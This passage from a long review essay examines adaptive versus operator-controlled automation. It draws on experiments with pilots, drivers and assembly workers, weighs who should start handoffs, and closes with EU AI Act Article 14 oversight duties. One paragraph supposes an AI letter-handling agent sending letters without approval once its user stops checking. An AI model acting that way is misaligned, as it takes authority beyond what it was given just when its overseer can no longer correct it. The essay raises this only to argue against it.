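Handing work back could also harm operators who miss failures because they are overloaded, since it adds to their workload. Participants had three tasks during the manual period instead of two.

Another experiment in Morrison's collection is more reassuring about returning a task to manual control. Twenty-four people who were not pilots worked by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes and then took it back. They did no worse than before, and on average about 4 per cent better. But they were returning to ordinary work, which is easier than taking over after an unexpected failure.

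### Switching at the right moment

*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) has the best timing control. Its 36 students, in three groups of 12, all did a joystick tracking task while counting high tones among low ones.

In the adaptive group, students did the tracking when their engagement index was below their own baseline, and the computer did it when it was above. Each student in the yoked group got the same schedule as a student in the adaptive group. Students in the third group got a random schedule with a similar number of switches.

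The adaptive group had an average tracking error of 8.55, compared with 11.06 for the yoked group and 10.45 for the random group. The adaptive group also rated its workload lower, at about 64 out of 100, compared with about 88 for the other groups.

These averages understate the effect of good timing, because they include a second trial in which the system deliberately reversed the timing. If the yoked and random groups each did about equally well in both trials, the averages imply that the adaptive group's error was about 5 with the intended timing and 12 with the reversed timing. The same students did both trials, so differences in ability cannot explain that gap.

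The yoked group matters because frequent switching can improve tracking even on a fixed schedule. Without that group, such an improvement could have been wrongly attributed to the brain signals. Prinzel and colleagues describe an experiment in which six pilots tracked better when control changed every 15 seconds than when it changed every 30 or 60 seconds. In a similar experiment with nine people, the 15-second schedule also gave the best tracking, but participants rated their workload higher, so they may have tracked better only because they were working harder.

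The 2001 experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that timing can matter, at least for this task. It did not test whether the students would notice if the automation failed. With the intended timing, the tracking also switched between the student and the automation about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds, which would be intolerable in most real jobs.

Good timing may also mean not switching at all for most of a shift. Prinzel and three other researchers found in 1997 that adaptive switching improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and made it worse at other levels.

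In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested a system that helped overloaded operators during a simulated task with uncrewed aircraft. A neural network estimated each operator's workload from brain and body signals, and the system gave help when the estimate was high. Operators performed better with this help than with no help or with help given at random times. They improved most when the researchers set the workload level that triggered help separately for each person instead of using a group average, which further supports using personal baselines.

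### The same aid at the same time

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) seems at first to provide even better evidence. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicle on five-minute missions. They had to identify targets from the air, get the ground vehicle past obstacles, answer radio messages and notice when a unit moved on a map.

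Each participant flew missions under three conditions. In one, they had no help. In another, an automated aid took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the aid came on halfway through only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the movements on the map. The results below are for the second half of the missions, except for the workload ratings, which cover the whole mission.

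| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both versions of the aid clearly helped. The adaptive version did better than the fixed one on map changes and workload, but the difference on questions about the situation was not statistically significant. Parasuraman and his colleagues concluded that adapting the aid to the individual had its own benefit. They give the advantage on map changes as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another, and the second figure is about right.

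However, nearly all the participants performed badly enough to trigger the adaptive aid. It came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as the fixed aid, so in those missions participants had the same help for the same length of time as in the fixed condition.

If the same help had produced the same results, participants would have noticed about 43 per cent of map changes in those 60 missions. To raise the overall average to 57.8 per cent, they would have had to notice 281 per cent of the changes in the other four, which is impossible, so the timing of the help cannot explain the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues also report that their results held when they excluded the participants who had not received the adaptive aid, leaving only people who got identical help. The extra benefit may have come from chance or some other difference between the conditions. The experiment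 shows that a target-recognition aid can free people to notice other things, but it provides almost no evidence on whether adapting the aid to the operator improves performance.

Other researchers have nevertheless cited it as evidence for adapting automation to the operator's performance. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2023) describes the fixed aid as "continuously available", but a continuously available aid would have made the comparison quite different.

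### Sensing without helping

Zhou and Liao proposed an alarm for people who watch construction sites for hazards. To limit false alarms, it becomes more sensitive when brain signals suggest the operator is likely to miss something, and less sensitive when the operator is doing well.

Researchers recorded the brain activity of 70 male construction workers as they looked at 120 photographs of building sites and judged whether each scene was safe. They then divided the workers into high, medium and low performers and trained a program to identify a worker's group from his brain signals. They analysed the recordings afterwards, and no worker received an alert during the task. The study may help engineers build an adaptive alarm, but it cannot show that such an alarm would prevent accidents.

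The groups also reflected how well each man did on the task overall. A program that can tell good hazard-spotters from poor ones cannot necessarily detect when a good one has stopped paying attention. An employer who only wants to give poorer spotters a more sensitive alarm could identify them with a photograph test, without using electrodes.

### Combining 35 studies

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined the results of 35 studies published since 2000. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean better results with adaptive automation. An effect of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64 per cent of people without it.

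| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The method was broadly reasonable. Johnson searched two databases and several journals, found 280 records, read about 50 papers in full and excluded about 15. Included studies had to compare adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work, and report enough data to calculate an effect.

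Mixing those two comparisons makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose an aid improves performance by 0.5 standard deviations over manual work, and adapting it adds nothing. If half the studies compared it with manual work and half with the same aid in fixed form, the average effect would still be 0.25. Some of the benefit that Johnson found could therefore come from automation in general. The averages also include systems in which the operator starts the change, as well as systems that adapt by themselves.

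Johnson planned to report how much the results varied between studies, but the paper gives no figures. An average of 0.35 could mean that nearly every system helped a little, or that half helped a lot and half did nothing. The second possibility may be closer, because Johnson says that participants were faster or more accurate in around half of the studies, and that the others often found little difference when workload was low. The paper does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot check the selection or try a different analysis.

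The averages are still a useful rough summary. They suggest that adaptive systems usually reduce workload and do not usually make performance worse. They are much weaker evidence that a designer should replace a good fixed aid with an adaptive one.

#### Bad timing and unexplained changes

Johnson warns that systems can do harm if they switch at the wrong time or without explanation. In one study, users came to distrust automation that changed modes too often or for no clear reason. In other studies, systems that stepped in after an operator performed poorly sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because an operator who has just made a mistake may also worry that the machine is about to take over.

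Johnson also reports that systems triggered by the operator's state helped most and those triggered by performance helped least, but does not give the size of either benefit. These warnings are plausible, but they are based on descriptions of individual studies rather than the combined results.

Morrison's collection contains some support for them. In one experiment, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes, and participants did worse on all three of their tasks when it switched more often. However, participants chose when to automate in half of the sessions, and those who were struggling may have done so more often. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the decline the switching caused.

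#### Does adapting preserve skill?

*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* lists preserving skills among the benefits that studies have shown. Johnson found very little evidence on this. Only two of the 35 studies tested how well people worked by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive support and those who had used fixed support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive support. None followed people long enough to measure whether they kept their skills.

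A system that gives operators regular manual work might well preserve skill better than one that never does. But an adaptive system that helps only in hard periods would leave them with the easy work, so they would get less practice at the hard work, where they need it most.

### Tired operators

In these experiments, the automation adapted to the operator's workload, engagement or performance. Far fewer experiments have tested automation that takes on more or less of the work when the operator is tired. Drowsiness monitors in cars respond to fatigue, but most warn the driver without changing how much of the driving is automated.

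More research covers tired people who use ordinary, fixed automation. In one of the most relevant experiments, published by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in 2011, participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and supported their repair. They did this once during the day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake.

The aids helped participants keep up their performance despite the lack of sleep, and the more automated aid helped more. Tired participants were more careful with the aid than rested ones and less prone to complacency and automation bias. They may have known that they were tired and tried to compensate. But they did worse on a secondary task and were more at risk of performing poorly when they had to return to manual control.

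This gives a designer some reason to offer more help late at night, but also a reason for caution. Suppose a tired operator handles 70 per cent of faults correctly alone, 95 per cent when an aid works and 50 per cent when it fails. If the aid fails on one fault in 50, the operator handles about 94 per cent of faults correctly with it. The extra automation would still be a mistake if the faults on which the aid fails were more than about 60 times as harmful as the others. This is possible in some industries, because an aid is most likely to fail on unusual faults.

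The experiment does not show that the aid should adapt to fatigue. If a more automated aid helps both rested and tired people, an employer could leave it on all the time. To justify adapting it, researchers would have to show that constant help harms rested operators enough to matter, for example by making them worse at catching failures, and that the system can detect fatigue well enough to avoid that harm. They would also have to show that a fatigue sensor works better than a simpler system that provides more help after midnight.

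### From students to professionals

Most of the evidence on adaptive automation comes from students or other people with little experience of the task. Some of the findings probably apply to professionals too, but the benefits may be larger or smaller for them.

Morrison's collection includes a direct comparison of 8 experienced pilots and 12 non-pilots, who all supervised the automated engine task without any periods of manual control.

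| Malfunctions caught | Pilots | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by hand | about 70% | about 75% |
| Supervising the automation | about 55% | about 32% |

The pilots also got worse when they supervised the automation, so the problem is not limited to beginners. But they lost about 15 percentage points, while the non-pilots lost 43. A period of manual control that only restored what people had lost would therefore help pilots about a third as much.

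Practice may also reduce the value of help. In the experiment with 24 non-pilots, automating one task improved performance on the other two, but the improvement shrank over four sessions. A controller with ten years of experience may have learned to handle most busy periods without help, and an aid that switches on without being requested could disrupt a method that already works.

The experiments also ran on a much shorter time scale than professional work. The vehicle missions lasted five minutes, the brain-signal trials 16 minutes and the monitoring sessions half an hour, and researchers had to include failures often enough to measure how people responded. A professional may work a ten-hour shift and not see a serious failure for years. Ten minutes of manual work could remind a student that failures happen because the student met another one soon afterwards. It might do much less for a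 pilot whose manual spells are nearly always uneventful, unless a simulator provides the failures.

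## Do the principles hold when the automation adapts, and who should start the change?

Billings's principles are easiest to apply to automation whose share of the work stays the same until the operator changes it. Adaptive automation changes its share by itself, so an operator can lose or regain a task without touching a control. She is still responsible for the result, even though she didn't choose when the automation would help.

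### The dispute over authority

Charles Billings and David Woods objected to this in 1994. Prinzel quotes them as calling the self-adapting automation of the time "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to fulfil their responsibility for safety. They thought that automation designed around the technology had already reduced pilots' involvement and weakened their situation awareness. In their view, a system that also decided who did which task would leave pilots with even less control.

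The engineer William Rouse argued in 1988 that the machine would probably often have to start the change, because the person who most needs help is the one with too much to do. He wanted it to give more help and require less interaction as the work became harder.

However, an operator who is too busy to arrange help may still have time to accept it. Suppose a controller needs 15 seconds to decide which task to hand over and find the right setting, but only two seconds to accept an offer. If the help saves her 20 seconds over the next minute, she gains only five seconds by arranging it herself, but 18 by accepting an offer. An offer also helps an operator who has not noticed that she is falling behind. Rouse's argument is therefore a good reason for the machine to offer help, but it justifies acting without an answer only when the operator cannot answer or there is no time to wait.

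The objection from authority also has limits, because a machine that flies the aircraft for an unconscious pilot takes no command away from him. An overloaded pilot, though, is still in command, perhaps badly, and loses some of that command with every task the machine takes. The hard cases are operators who can answer but may answer wrongly.

Billings wanted automation to monitor the operator, because people make mistakes. That supports measuring how well a pilot is doing, and perhaps how alert she is, and telling her about it, but the machine needs some further justification before it takes a task away from her. Similarly, a first officer who notices that the captain is tired would normally mention it and offer to handle the radios, and would take the controls without his agreement only in an emergency.

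### What the operator has to keep track of

An operator of fixed automation needs to know what the machine is doing. With an adaptive system, she also needs to know which tasks are currently hers. If the system can take over any of four tasks, there are 16 ways to divide the work, and the division may change several times in ten minutes. The worst mistake is to think the machine is still managing the fuel after it has handed that task back to her, because then nobody is managing it.

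A second pilot makes this harder. Prinzel cites Earl Wiener's observation that computerised cockpits had already made it hard for each pilot to see what the other was doing, and had blurred the division of duties. He also cites a 1986 analysis that attributed 26 per cent of aviation accidents to inadequate cross-checking by the second crew member. Prinzel thought adaptive automation could raise this figure dramatically unless the crew could see clearly what it was doing. For example, if the system takes over the radios because the first officer seems overloaded, the captain needs to know too. But informing him also reveals something about her condition that she may not want to share.

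Adaptive automation harms predictability more than information, because a better display cannot fully restore predictability. Billings expected pilots to spot faults by comparing what the aircraft is doing with what it normally does. But a system that responds to body signals may take over the radios ten miles from the runway on Monday and leave them with the pilot on Tuesday, in the same weather and traffic, because she slept better. To predict this, she would have to predict her own heart rate. If an unexpected change startles her and her heart beats faster, the system may treat this as a sign of greater overload.

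Designers can recover some predictability by limiting what the system can change. If it can take over only the radios, the pilot knows what it will do, though she may not know when. Having a mission event trigger the takeover makes the system more predictable still, because she can see the event coming. For example, a system that always takes over the radios when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet is about as predictable as a fixed one.

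### Training for a trigger that can be wrong

Operators of adaptive automation have to learn how the trigger that switches it on can fail, as well as how the automation can fail once it is on. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) recommends that pilots practise with false alarms, missed detections, lost sensors and conflicting recommendations.

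Missed detections may be the most dangerous of these. A pilot who has received help in every busy period for a year may wait for it when she should be dropping a less urgent task. If the system fails to detect her overload, she could be worse off than a pilot who never had it. The Berlin experiments on missed faults suggest that a classroom warning would not be enough to prevent this. Trainers could sometimes turn off the help during a demanding simulator session without telling the pilot, so that she learns to notice when it is missing.

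Pilots also need to experience the opposite error, in which the system takes over a task they were handling well. They have to learn how to take the task back, or how to work around the change if they can't. Instructors can create overload at any time by adding traffic, but fatigue is harder to arrange because they would have to hold some sessions at the end of a night shift, when pilots will probably remember less of what they learn.

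### Asking someone who may be unfit to decide

When a system estimates that an operator is overloaded or tired and asks whether she wants help, there is reason to doubt her judgement. But if the estimate is wrong, her judgement is fine, and her refusal is the best available evidence of the mistake.

The value of an answer depends on how often the detector is right. Suppose only 27 of every 100 alarms are correct, as with the fatigue detector described earlier. Suppose also that impaired operators accept help 60 per cent of the time and fit operators 10 per cent.

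| What the system does after 100 alarms | Impaired operators helped | Fit operators who lose a task |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 16 | 7 |
| Takes over without asking | 27 | 73 |

Taking over without asking helps 11 more impaired operators, but it also takes a task from 66 more operators who are fit. On these figures, it is the better policy only if failing to help an impaired operator does more than six times as much harm as needlessly taking a task from a fit one.

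Late in a night shift, the same detector might be right 82 times in 100. Taking over without asking would then help about 33 more impaired operators and take a task from about 16 more fit ones. It would be the better policy even if a needless takeover were nearly as harmful as leaving an impaired operator without help. The better the detector, the stronger Rouse's case is relative to that of Billings and Woods, so their reservation about the technology's state of development was sensible.

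False offers, like false alarms, may also lead to disuse, so fewer than 60 per cent of impaired operators might accept an offer once they are used to the system.

### Letting the operator start the change

Adaptable automation avoids some of these problems because the operator decides when to change the division of work, so she knows what has changed. She can also prepare for things that no sensor can detect, such as a difficult conversation she expects to have with another controller in five minutes.

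Gloria Calhoun, who studies how people supervise uncrewed aircraft, argued for this approach in a 2022 paper, "Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation". *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) summarises her argument for prioritising human authority, which rests on concerns about trust, transparency and accountability. Changes that operators cannot predict, or that seem unreasonable to them, can weaken their acceptance of the system and their situation awareness. Calhoun also found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation.

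Ten years earlier, Calhoun and three colleagues had been more favourable to adaptive systems. They thought adaptable automation could reduce complacency and improve attention, performance and confidence, but could also increase workload. They therefore suggested that a system that rebalances the work itself might give better results overall. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, similarly note that choosing the right amount of automation is an extra task, which a pilot may have to do when she is already overtaxed.

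#### Tired drivers with a choice

Workload is one problem, and another is that operators may make bad choices about when to use automation. *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2012) tested whether drivers who control the automation can use it to manage their fatigue. Participants drove for 35 minutes on a monotonous simulated road. One group could switch on full automation when they wanted to, and the other had no automation. Automation was unavailable in the last five minutes, when the drivers had to respond to an emergency.

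Having the choice did not relieve fatigue or stress. Drivers who were tired before the drive were more likely to use the automation, but those who used it became more distressed, especially if they were prone to fatigue. In the emergency, the group that had been offered automation was slower to start steering. Neubauer and colleagues concluded that optional automation seems to pose the same dangers to engagement and alertness as automation imposed on the driver.

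This makes sense if the drivers had passive fatigue, because switching on the automation relieves a driver's boredom immediately but leaves her with a job that is even duller than driving.

It is less clear which drivers chose the automation. *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, a set of slides by Matthews, one of the researchers, compares 44 people who used it with 49 who did not. The slides list greater engagement before the drive as a predictor of greater use, which seems to contradict the published finding about tired drivers. The finding about slower steering does not depend on which version is right.

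Matthews also describes a two-hour simulation in which people supervised several uncrewed aircraft. The automation helped with a difficult surveillance task, but the operators followed its recommendations less over time. Fatigue may therefore lead to disuse as well as overuse. Matthews advises, "Don't trust the driver to manage automation".

That conclusion is stronger than the driving experiment supports. Neubauer and colleagues compared optional automation with no automation, so the experiment does not show that a machine would have chosen better. An adaptive system that automated more whenever the driver seemed tired would have made the same mistake. The result is good evidence against relying on drivers to manage passive fatigue by themselves, but it gives little reason to let the car decide.

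A system may do better by giving a bored driver something to do. In another experiment that Matthews describes, drivers who replied to text messages during automated driving responded faster to an emergency afterwards, but texting slowed responses after ordinary driving. A similar experiment with voice messages found no effect on response times, and Matthews considers it unclear whether such tasks are a practical remedy. Still, the opposite effects of texting suggest that the right intervention depends on what the driver was doing before.

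#### Direct comparisons

Few experiments have compared adaptive and adaptable automation directly, and their results differ. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues compared their adaptive system, which used brain signals, with an adaptable one, in which people switched the automation themselves. People using the adaptive system reported lower workload and knew more about the gauge settings. But the researchers tested the two systems in separate experiments, so differences between the groups may partly explain the results.

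In 2012, Jürgen Sauer and two colleagues compared adaptable automation, which operators control themselves, with two kinds of adaptive automation, one triggered by events and the other by performance. Participants ran a simulated industrial process in quiet and in noise. No version had a clear advantage in performance, but people using adaptable automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident, as Calhoun would expect.

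The 2025 production study compared both approaches in a physical task. Twenty-seven people assembled gearboxes with a robot arm that held and placed the parts. For 10 of them, the robot always moved at 65 per cent of its maximum speed. Another 11 could choose 30, 65 or 100 per cent by pressing a button. For the remaining six, the robot adjusted its speed to their distance, running at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away and stopping at 25 centimetres.

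| Measure | Fixed speed | Chosen by the person | Set by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per gearbox | 446 s | 381 s | 320 s |
| Absorption in the work | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Rated demands of the task | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The adaptive robot was significantly faster than the adaptable one. Absorption differed significantly only between the adaptive and fixed robots. People who could choose the speed felt significantly more autonomous than those with the fixed robot. The groups did not differ in satisfaction with the collaboration.

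The adaptive robot's speed advantage depended on how people used the manual control. Anyone who pressed the button for full speed at the start would have had a robot at least as fast. But participants changed the speed only about once on average over the whole session, and some evidently left it slower than they needed to. They may have felt safer that way or been too absorbed in the gearbox to think about the setting.

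The comparison with the fixed robot is less informative, because the researchers could have set its speed higher. The other differences are also uncertain, because the adaptive group had only six people. The robot responded to where people were, which a camera can measure fairly directly, so the result is a good argument for automatic adjustment when the right setting depends on something visible and changes every few seconds. It provides much less evidence about a system that has to infer whether someone is tired.

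### An experiment with Army pilots

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested two of the disputed design choices together: whether the system should ask before transferring a task, and how much of its reasoning it should show.

Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four computer tasks at once. They responded to warning lights, tuned radios according to spoken instructions, kept a drifting circle on a target and maintained the fuel level in two tanks. The system could take over any of these tasks. Its target scores were 85 per cent on tracking and 80 per cent on the others, about the level of a novice or slightly better.

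The adaptive system worked as follows:

1. A model gave each of 192 possible combinations of task demands a workload score.
2. The computer used these scores to track workload over the previous ten seconds and predict it for the next five.
3. When workload crossed an upper threshold, it picked the task whose automation should reduce workload most.
4. When workload fell below a lower threshold, it picked a task to give back.

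With voluntary handoffs, the switch for the chosen task changed colour and the pilot decided whether to use it. With forced handoffs, the system made the change, and the pilot could neither undo it nor automate anything else. The "transparent" display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and both thresholds, and gave pilots some control over how the system made its decisions. The "opaque" display had only the switches. Each pilot did one ten-minute session with each combination, in an order that varied between pilots.

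#### What the researchers concluded

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display increased workload, while the handoff method had no significant overall effect on workload. Voluntary handoffs improved the pilots' trust and their situation awareness, particularly their understanding of what was going on. The best combination was the opaque display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was the transparent display with forced handoffs. They recommend that Army aircraft use opaque displays and ask for consent by default, with explanations available during training, in quieter periods or on request.

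The advice to ask for consent fits Billings's principles, but the advice to hide the system's reasons does not. The table below gives some of the averages behind these conclusions. Higher scores mean better performance and situation awareness.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
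| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

#### Did the transparent display do harm?

The pilots' average workload ratings were nearly the same with both displays, so they do not support the conclusion that transparency made the work harder. When the researchers analysed the ten workload measures separately, only two differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the transparent one.

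The most likely explanation is that Vogl and colleagues misread the signs of their scores. Before the analysis, they reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean a higher workload, which turned an efficiency of 0.83 into −0.83 and 0.62 into −0.62. The opaque display has the higher reversed score because its efficiency was lower, but they interpret this as better multitasking. The warning-light scores have the same problem. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) defines that score, before reversal, as rising when people respond faster. The pilots therefore responded faster with the transparent display.

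Alternatively, the averages may be wrong and the text right, but they cannot both be correct. The results on situation awareness have a similar conflict. The text says pilots made better predictions with the opaque display, but they scored about 0.63 on prediction with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one. Pilots did score higher on understanding with the opaque display, at 0.78 compared with 0.70.

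Even if the text is right about workload, the experiment tested only one design, an extra panel with a graph and adjustable settings. A designer could instead give the reason for a change in three words next to the switch, which would probably take much less attention. In van de Merwe's review of other experiments, transparency generally did not add to workload. The recommendation to hide the system's reasons from Army pilots therefore has little support until somebody resolves the conflict.

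#### Did voluntary handoffs help?

The case for asking first is stronger. The pilots' understanding averaged about 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and the advantage appeared with both displays. Their radio scores averaged 69 with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones. Both differences were highly significant.

One question about understanding was which tasks had been automated at any time in the previous round. Pilots who had switched on the automation themselves would find this easier to remember. The result still matters, because adaptive automation can leave pilots unsure who has been doing what, but it may not mean that they understood the rest of the situation better. On questions about what they could currently see, pilots did slightly better with forced handoffs, perhaps because they had to keep checking what the system had done.

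The result on trust is weaker. Pilots' questionnaire answers barely differed between the conditions, and only one of the seven trust measures changed significantly. The pilots spent about 13 per cent of their gaze time on the fuel task while it was automated with voluntary handoffs, and 26 per cent with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust. It could also be complacency, because an aid that scores only 80 per cent needs some checking. To tell the difference, the researchers would need to know whether the pilots caught its mistakes.

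The forced condition was also unusually strict, because a pilot who lost a task could not take it back, however well he had been doing it. The experiment compares asking for consent with allowing no choice, so it does not show how pilots would respond to a system that acts first but can be overruled.

#### Would the result hold in an aircraft?

The system had no sensors. It identified active tasks from the computer's schedule, so it avoided the noise and delay of real body signals. An aircraft system that relied on those signals would more often take a task from a pilot who was coping well. Voluntary handoffs might then have an even larger advantage, since the pilot could refuse.

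Fatigue could shift the result the other way. These pilots had slept for about seven and a half hours, rated their sleepiness at 2.6 on a scale where higher means sleepier, and were well able to judge an offer of help. The experiment cannot show what happens when a pilot is exhausted, which is the main concern in Rouse's argument, or cannot respond at all.

Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that trust may develop over longer periods and that the simulation lacked the complexity and stakes of real missions. In the simulation, a pilot who wrongly refused help only lost some points. For now, the experiment supports asking alert operators before moving their tasks, but it does not show what to do when operators are not alert.

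### Designs between asking and taking over

Designers have options between a system that always waits for the operator and one that never does. The main alternatives differ most when the system wrongly judges a fit operator to be unfit and when the operator cannot respond.

| Design | Fit operator, false trigger | Operator who cannot respond |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Can ignore it | Gets no help |
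| Veto with a time limit | Must cancel it in time | Gets help after the delay |
| Rule agreed beforehand | Gets help she may not need | Gets help if the rule covers it |
| Delegation by "plays" | Has no trigger to deal with | Gets help only if she has already asked |
| Forced takeover | Loses the task | Gets help immediately |

A suggestion should name a specific task, such as "Take over the radios?", so that the operator only has to answer yes or no. "Do you need help?" leaves the operator to work out the answer. Asking may also improve the operator's situation awareness without adding much workload. *Collabor-Action!* (Bezerra, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a robot had this effect by deliberately acting less independently than it could.

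A veto suits help that is easy to reverse and that the operator would probably want. But the time limit is hard to choose, because the people who most need help may also be the slowest to object. *Asleep at the automated wheel* describes drivers who had to take over from an automated car. About 30 per cent of those who lacked sleep were slower to switch the automation off, averaging 3.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for drivers after a long drive. Their times also varied more than twice as much. A time limit based on the average driver would be too short for some of these people, and the system would treat their slowness as consent.

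#### Rules agreed beforehand

An operator can also decide when the system should take over before she is busy or tired. A controller might agree at the start of her shift that the system will handle routine transfers whenever she has more than eight aircraft. She then knows what will happen and roughly when, and she doesn't have to answer a question during the busiest part of the day. Inagaki recommended such advance approval for emergency actions, but it may be even more useful for ordinary help, because the operator can try a rule for a week and then change it.

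A harder decision is whether she can cancel the rule once it applies. If she can, a bad decision made while tired can defeat its purpose, but if she cannot, she has given up command for the rest of the shift. A reasonable compromise is to let her cancel it with a deliberate action, such as holding a button for two seconds, and to record each time she does. The record would show later whether she usually had a good reason.

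Midwood proposes a graded version for future fighter aircraft. If there is weak evidence that a pilot is in trouble, the system should keep monitoring or ask for confirmation. If the evidence is moderate, the system could simplify the display or postpone a task. Only strong evidence and severe consequences would justify recommending a transfer or starting an action that the pilot had authorised before the flight. The pilot should always be able to see whether the system is advising, asking for consent or acting in an emergency. Midwood expects graded, reversible help to work better than an abrupt change of control when there is time for it, but offers this as a proposition to test.

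#### Plays

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that operators delegate work to automation the way a sports team uses a playbook. Everyone knows what each play involves, so the captain can start a complicated plan with one word. The supervisor of several uncrewed aircraft might call "search this valley", add that one aircraft must stay in reserve, and leave the system to work out the routes. If she has more time, she can specify the routes herself.

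Rouse's strongest argument against leaving the operator to start a change was the effort it takes, and plays reduce that effort. Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off between what the whole system can do, how much work the person has to do and how unpredictable the automation is. A fully adaptable system is more predictable than an adaptive one but gives the operator more work. With plays, the operator does much of that work in advance, when learning what each play means.

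Someone still has to notice that a play is needed, and an unusual problem may have no suitable play. The system could help with the first difficulty by suggesting a play the operator already understands, such as "search this valley", when it detects that she is falling behind. She could accept the suggestion, change it or ignore it.

#### When the operator does not respond

Forced takeover is easiest to justify when the operator is incapacitated. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, for example, has saved pilots who were unconscious. If there is time, the system should check whether the operator can respond before taking over. A car could first show a message, then sound an alarm and finally shake the seat. A driver who does not respond to all three for ten seconds is much more likely to be incapacitated than one whose blinks have become a little longer. The car could then slow down and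 stop somewhere safe, without needing to continue the trip.

Handing a task back to the operator requires more caution than taking it away. The Army system returned tasks when workload was low, and in the forced condition it did so without the operator's approval. An operator with little to do may be bored, distracted or asleep, so low workload alone does not show that she is ready. The earlier review by Vogl and colleagues recommends ample warning before automation gives up control. If the automation can safely continue, it should also wait until the operator confirms that she has the task.

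An AI agent can often adapt most safely by doing less. Suppose the agent that handles someone's letters notices that she has begun to approve each one within a second. It could postpone the letters that can wait until morning and tell her which ones can't. Sending more letters without her approval would also reduce her workload, but it would give the agent more authority just when she has stopped checking its work.

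## What do laws, regulators and AI companies require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to making Billings's principles law for AI systems. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and many AI medical devices. The article mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system, while the deployer, the organisation that uses it, has separate duties. An AI agent that handles someone's letters is usually not high-risk, so Article 14 does not protect its user.

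Companies could try to show that they comply with such rules by installing a stop button, filing a training record or measuring how many errors their operators catch. Only the measurement is good evidence that the oversight works, and few of the rules clearly require it.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things. The table's second column paraphrases the Act. The last two columns contain suggested evidence that the Act does not specify.

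| Clause | What the person must be able to do | Easy evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | A manual | Operators recognise cases outside the limits |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Operators reject most wrong advice in a test |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation beside each result | Operators can say what a result means for the case |
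| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A "reject" button | Operators reject the right cases |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A stop button | Trials show that people stop it in time |

Clause (b) requires the least, since it covers only awareness of the problem. The doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI still scored much lower when the advice was wrong, so awareness is not enough to make operators catch errors reliably.

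Clause (d) depends heavily on the employer. A provider can supply a "reject" button but cannot stop a manager from punishing people who press it. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A certificate may be reasonable evidence of training, but an inspector would have to find out what happened to employees who overruled the system to judge whether they had authority.

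Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures. The pathologists interviewed by Hornbæk and colleagues wanted much of this information. An inspector can check the instructions by reading them, but would have to question the operators to find out whether they understood them.

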